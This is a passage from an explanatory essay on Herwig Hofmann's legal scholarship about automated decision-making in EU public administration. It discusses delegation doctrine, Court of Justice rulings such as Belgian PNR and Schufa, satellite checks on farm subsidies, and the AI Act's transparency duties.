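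These are mostly items for further work, and the authors call the intended result "ReNEUAL 2.0". They found less to build on than in 2014, because EU legislation offered few good examples to copy. They also objected that the proposed AI Act applied the same rules to companies and public authorities.

### Competition authorities

Hofmann next studied one field, competition law enforcement, with Isabella Lorenzoni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Luxembourg. In 2021 and 2022 Lorenzoni interviewed officials at the competition authorities of Belgium, France, Italy, Greece, Luxembourg and Sweden. The Commission and the German and Estonian authorities replied in writing.

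In *Future Challenges for Automation in Competition Law Enforcement*, Hofmann and Lorenzoni (2023) found that these authorities mainly used software to decide what to investigate. Greece's authority collected published prices and looked for suspicious movements. Italy's had trained a model to work out how Amazon chooses the seller it features on a product page, and found that price and customer reviews did not always determine the choice.

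Several authorities said a lack of data held them back. A program that detects cartels needs examples of markets with and without collusion, and the French authority had no such training set. Companies also don't disclose their costs and quantities unless an authority formally demands them.

Hofmann and Lorenzoni also describe an incentive that could lead officials to defer to software. An official who follows the system and turns out to be wrong may escape blame, whereas one who departs from it must explain why, often without the technical knowledge to do so. This is an argument about how offices work, not a finding from the interviews, but better training might not remove the incentive.

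The field has continued to grow. *Computational Antitrust*, a later survey, draws on contributions from 25 agencies worldwide and describes a fundamental shift in how they detect and pursue violations.

### The 2024 book and later work

By 2023 Hofmann was presenting the subject to practitioners as well as scholars. In November he gave a seminar on AI in European public law to judges from Germany and Luxembourg. That year he also wrote an article, *Evolving AI-based Automation*, with Galetta, his colleague from ReNEUAL. They argue that public bodies can use AI lawfully if, among other things, a legal basis sets out in some detail what the system may do (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023).

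INDIGO's main publication, *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law*, came out with Oxford University Press in August 2024 and is free to read online. Hofmann wrote the first two of its eleven chapters, on ADM in EU public law and on cyber delegation, and co-wrote the conclusion with Pflücke. Mir covers administrative procedure, and Schneider and two colleagues cover the regulation of online platforms. Other chapters are about border control, health databases during the COVID-19 pandemic, political advertising, court cases on ADM and technical methods for explaining what an AI system has done.

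The first chapter reuses much of the 2021 working paper but updates it to reflect how far the technology had moved. In 2021 Hofmann distinguished programs that follow explicit rules from those that learn from examples or find patterns unaided. In 2024 he gives more space to generative AI, which produces text by calculating what is likely to come next. He now doubts that publishing a general-purpose system's source code would help someone understand a particular decision. He cites the French code of administrative procedure, on which he had advised the French government, as an early attempt at transparency about algorithms.

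*Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Pesch, Hofmann and Pflücke, 2025) considers whether such models could make administrative decisions more efficient and also help the people affected to understand and challenge those decisions. In *Rethinking the Notion of the File*, published on Verfassungsblog in December 2025 as part of an online debate about algorithms and asylum seekers, Hofmann returned to the records behind a decision. A file used to consist of the documents that officials had consulted. Hofmann argues that it must now also identify the data, settings and main datasets that an automated system used, in a form people can read. This extends the traceability that he and Tidghi had discussed for shared information in 2014 to whole procedures.

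## What does Hofmann think the law should require of automated decisions?

Hofmann thinks the EU already has most of the principles it needs to govern automated decisions. He thinks legislation should set the essential criteria before an authority uses a system, the authority should test the system before and during use, and each decision should be supported by a record of the data used to make it. He argues this in his 2023 article with Galetta and in three chapters of his 2024 book with Pflücke.

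Farm subsidies offer a way to test the argument. When the INDIGO researchers looked into them in 2021, national authorities had to inspect 5% of subsidised crops on the ground. A pilot scheme in six countries, driven by the European Space Agency, aimed to monitor every field by satellite instead. Machine-learning software helped to interpret the images and raised an alert when a farmer seemed to be breaking the rules. An official then zoomed in on the image or visited the field before the authority refused or reclaimed any money. A 2018 Commission regulation permits such monitoring but does not mention AI, as Oriol Mir notes in his chapter of the book.

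### Software that works like a rule

Hofmann puts software on the same level as executive rules, which come between a statute and the individual decision. If a program treats a field as abandoned when it is still brown in June, that criterion determines in advance how the authority will classify every field in the country, much as a regulation would.

Yet code is not law under Article 52(1) of the Charter, because a law that limits people's rights must appear in official, published sources where they can find it. Hofmann cites Heinrich (2009), in which staff removed a passenger from a plane for carrying tennis racquets. The EU had never published its list of items banned from cabins, so the Court of Justice held that the list could not bind him. Code is even harder to consult, because it is often proprietary and only specialists can read it.

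People also cannot challenge code directly, because the Court can annul acts of EU bodies and a program is not such an act. For the same reason, someone contesting a decision cannot challenge the program indirectly, as they could an unlawful regulation. A farmer can challenge only the decision on their own subsidy, and a judge can review that decision only against criteria in a legal text. Hofmann therefore wants laws that authorise automated decision-making to be more detailed than laws that leave decisions to officials.

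### What legislation must settle in advance

Hofmann relies mainly on Poland v Parliament (2022). Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes online platforms liable for material that their users upload without permission, so large platforms have to filter uploads automatically. In doing so, they weigh copyright against freedom of expression. The Court held that legislation must lay down "clear and precise rules" for such interference with rights, and that these rules are needed even more when the process is automated.

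Poland lost the case, however. The Court found the directive's safeguards sufficient, even though the directive let platforms choose their own filtering methods. Judges may therefore accept much less detail than Hofmann would like.

He also relies on two older limits on delegation. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) reserves the essential elements of a policy for legislation. A legislator that lets the Commission supplement a law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The article covers only the Commission's "delegated acts", but Hofmann treats it as a general standard.

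The other limit comes from Meroni (1958), in which a forerunner of the Commission had passed some of its powers to private bodies under Belgian law. The Court held that an authority may delegate clearly defined executive powers, which it must supervise, but not wide discretion. Later judgments let EU agencies exercise discretion within a framework set by legislation. Hofmann would allow software no more discretion than that, and would not let it decide how to balance basic values.

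Delegation is risky because whoever hands over a task usually knows less about how it is going than whoever does it. Software widens this gap by processing more data than any official could read and finding correlations nobody had looked for. Contractors can widen it further. For example, eu-LISA was to have no access to the training data for the biometric system it had ordered.

Hofmann concludes that the law should specify the data a system may use, the criteria for weighing them, the steps of the procedure it assists, and who is responsible for each part. Executive rules can supply some of the detail. In the farm case, he expects the 2018 regulation itself, not just the software, to set out how authorities balance farmers' rights. But the regulation never mentions AI, so it can hardly do this for the analysis of the images.

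### Testing before and after use

Hofmann supports impact assessments before an authority deploys a system. Article II-3 of the Model Rules already provided for them when the executive makes general rules, and the European Law Institute published a more specific model for algorithmic systems in 2022. Mir gives the practical reason that an authority will apply the same program to many people, and that those hurt most by an error are often the least able to defend themselves.

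Hofmann thinks checks must continue once an automated system is running. He bases this on the duty to supervise in Meroni, on Schrems I, which required the Commission to revisit its data-transfer decisions regularly, and on La Quadrature du Net (2020). The last case concerned French rules on the automated analysis of telephone and internet users' traffic and location data to detect terrorist threats. The Court required specific and reliable criteria, regular re-examination of those criteria and the databases, and effective review by a court or an independent body of the decision to authorise the analysis. It also required a human to re-examine each match before an authority acted against anyone.

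Such systems can make many mistakes. The Belgian PNR judgment (2022) dealt with the automated screening of air passengers' booking data, known as passenger name records. Mir, citing the judgment, reports that as many as five out of six people the screening flagged were false positives. The Court said authorities must use this kind of experience to improve their criteria.

In the farm case, an authority could check the software's alerts against field inspections before relying on them. It would also have to keep inspecting some fields without alerts to find out what the software misses. Mir thinks that an authority that found a systematic error should reopen past decisions without waiting for farmers to complain.

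A review achieves little if the authority cannot give the system up. Láncos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, lists sunk costs among the risks of digitalisation and reversibility among the qualities to look for. Hofmann's chapters contain little about this problem and focus more on certification. Under the draft AI Act, a system that met certain technical standards would count as compliant with the law, but private or semi-private bodies write these standards and the public generally cannot read them. Hofmann doubts that checking inaccessible code against inaccessible standards would satisfy Article 52(1).

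### The record behind each decision

The duty of care also requires an authority's reasons to show that it examined the relevant facts fully and impartially. EU courts check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it is complete enough to support the conclusion. Galetta and Hofmann argue that automated decisions need fuller reasons than ordinary ones because the software works from probabilities rather than from causes, as an official would. The authority should disclose that it used software, identify the data, and explain how the system processed them and how the output affected the decision.

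A farmer who lost a subsidy would then learn which images the authority had used, how the software had classified the field and what the official had seen on closer inspection. The farmer could reply that hail had destroyed the crop the week before, or that the image showed a neighbour's land.

Source code would help this farmer little. It may show how a system works in general, but a trained model's output depends on numerical weights derived from data, and even its programmers may be unable to trace a particular result through them. The code for a general-purpose language model is even less informative, because it was not written for the administrative task.

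Galetta and Hofmann cite France, where people can request information about the algorithm behind a decision, and say the early experience is not particularly promising. They give no figures, and their criticism seems too broad. According to Mir, the French rules entitle a person to know what data were used, where they came from and how they were weighted in that person's case, which is close to what Galetta and Hofmann want.

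The duty of care may also oblige authorities to use ADM. An authority must take into account any relevant data of good quality, and Hofmann thinks it must "arguably" use available software if it needs software to analyse the data. For example, an authority that refuses access to documents because screening them would take too long has a weaker excuse if a program could do the screening. A farm authority might also have to consult satellite images that support a farmer's account.

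The most speculative part of Hofmann's argument is that the duty of care could require an authority to use software. He cites no judgment that requires this, and the duty concerns the facts behind a decision rather than the tools used to establish them. The duty could also count both for and against using the most accurate system available if nobody could explain that system's results.

### Why a signature may not be a check

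Many legal safeguards apply only when no human takes part in a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An authority might therefore have an official sign each decision and assume that the safeguards no longer apply.

Galetta and Hofmann call this a *trompe-l'œil*, an optical illusion. The official who makes the final decision often cannot search all the databases by hand, and would rarely have time to. Psychologists describe a tendency to trust machines too much, but Galetta and Hofmann think the procedure itself pushes officials towards the proposed result. Mir adds that in many documented failures of automated systems in the United States, a human made the final decision and did not notice the error.

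The Court of Justice has moved in the same direction. Its Schufa judgment (2023) concerned a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws "strongly" on it, even though someone at the bank makes the final choice. Biber's *Between Humans and Machines* (2024) describes the case as the first on this GDPR right to reach the Court.

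The check on farm subsidies looks more substantial because the official can see the field, but it still depends on the official having time to look and freedom to disagree. The GDPR protects only individuals, so a farm run as a company would have to rely on the general principles of good administration.

### Self-learning systems

The Belgian PNR judgment poses the greatest difficulty for Hofmann's position. An EU directive allows authorities to screen passengers against "pre-determined criteria". The Court held that this wording rules out self-learning AI systems that can change the assessment process, particularly its criteria or their weighting, "without human intervention or review".

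Hofmann reads the Court's remark narrowly. He thinks it may have been an aside that did not decide the case, and that it refers to final decisions made by AI. In his view, the Court excluded only technology whose workings humans cannot review. So authorities may still use machine learning if they can establish what information it used and what criteria it applied.

Mir reads the judgment more strictly. He says the Court ruled against machine learning in this kind of risk assessment because it conflicts with predetermined criteria, hinders human review of the matches, and deprives people of an effective remedy, since its opacity keeps them from finding out why the system flagged them.

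Mir's argument seems stronger on passenger screening. A human must check each match, so the screening does not produce final decisions, and the Court's objection therefore cannot be limited to final decisions. The point about opacity would also apply to a model that stopped learning before anyone used it.

Hofmann argues elsewhere that Article 52(1) requires predetermined criteria for automated interference with rights in general. That makes it harder for him to limit the Court's objection to air travel by replying that the judgment interprets the wording of one directive.

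The satellite system might be acceptable under either reading, because an official can look at the image and judge whether there is a crop in the field. Nobody can check in this way whether a passenger is likely to commit a crime.

### Recording how a model weighs data

An authority can log what data went into a system and what came out, but recording how a machine-learning model weighed the data is much harder. Hofmann concedes that current systems generally do not provide this information or show that a less restrictive alternative was considered.

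One response is to use further software to explain the result, for instance by changing one input at a time and measuring how the output changes. In 2023 Galetta and Hofmann warned that the considerations this software had learned to present as legitimate might differ from those that influenced the decision. A year later, Hofmann and Pflücke concluded that outsiders should increasingly use such explanatory models to probe an algorithm, but accepted that the models do not fully reveal what information the system took into account. They do not say how an authority should guard against the mismatch that Galetta and Hofmann described.

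In the farm checks, the authority can largely avoid this problem by basing its reasons on the image and the field visit. A risk score provides no such independent evidence. If the official cannot justify the decision without the score, Hofmann's standard would seem to rule the system out, whether or not the Court has banned machine learning.

### Is software a delegate?

An obvious objection to Hofmann's notion of "cyber delegation" is that software, unlike the people or bodies that are normally delegates, cannot hold powers or answer for their use, and the authority remains legally responsible. Hofmann thinks the notion fits better as a system takes over more stages of a procedure, but that the limits on delegation are also useful for simpler tools. He had already asked in *Automated Decision-Making and Delegation* (Hofmann, 2022) what procedures "increasingly autonomous" systems would need.

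Other scholars approach the issue differently. *Aligning Algorithmic Regulation and the Rule of Law* identifies delegating human authority and control as a particular source of danger. Mir reports that some administrative lawyers in Spain equate algorithms with regulations, while others regard them as mere technical instruments. Mir takes a middle position, arguing that the rules inside a program may work like legal rules in practice but have no legal force unless a competent body adopts and publishes them. In Mir's view, if these rules contradict the law, a court should annul the decisions that follow from them.

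Mir reaches many of Hofmann's conclusions, including the need for impact assessments, without the theory of delegation. But the theory adds a reason to demand more of the legislator. It also applies quite literally to private contractors, because a company that designs a public system is a separate body whose choices the authority may not be able to see.

Alejandro Huergo Lora, a Spanish scholar whom Mir cites, argues that automated steps should not face stricter requirements than the same steps taken by humans. In Spain an official can choose whom to inspect without giving reasons, so by this argument no reasons should be required when software chooses which farms to inspect. Hofmann's best answer is probably that a program's criterion affects every farm, while one official's hunch affects only a few. That supports testing the program and publishing its main criteria, but it is a weaker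 argument for giving every inspected farmer an individual explanation.

### The AI Act and the Court since 2024

The 2024 book mostly discusses the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Hofmann thought the draft demanded little transparency. It required documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, but did not connect them to the reasons an authority must give an individual for a decision.

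The Act the EU adopted in 2024 goes further. Mir notes that the final text includes, with considerable changes, the Parliament's proposals for impact assessments and for informing the people affected. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most high-risk systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on such a system have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

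These duties cover only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that determine who receives "essential public assistance benefits", but farm subsidies do not obviously qualify. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, although Hofmann counts such software as ADM. The Act does not authorise any public body to use a system, so the legal basis he asks for must come from another law. The main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those for listed uses to December 2027 at the latest.

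The Court of Justice came closer to Hofmann's view of explanations in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that disclosing a complex formula or algorithm would not be enough. If a company invokes trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

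The judgment supports Hofmann's doubts about source code. It also suggests that telling someone how far different data would have changed the result may be an adequate explanation. Galetta and Hofmann showed less trust in such after-the-fact reconstruction in 2023. Because the case concerned a private company's duties under data protection law, it does not settle how much detail a public authority must give under Article 41 of the Charter.
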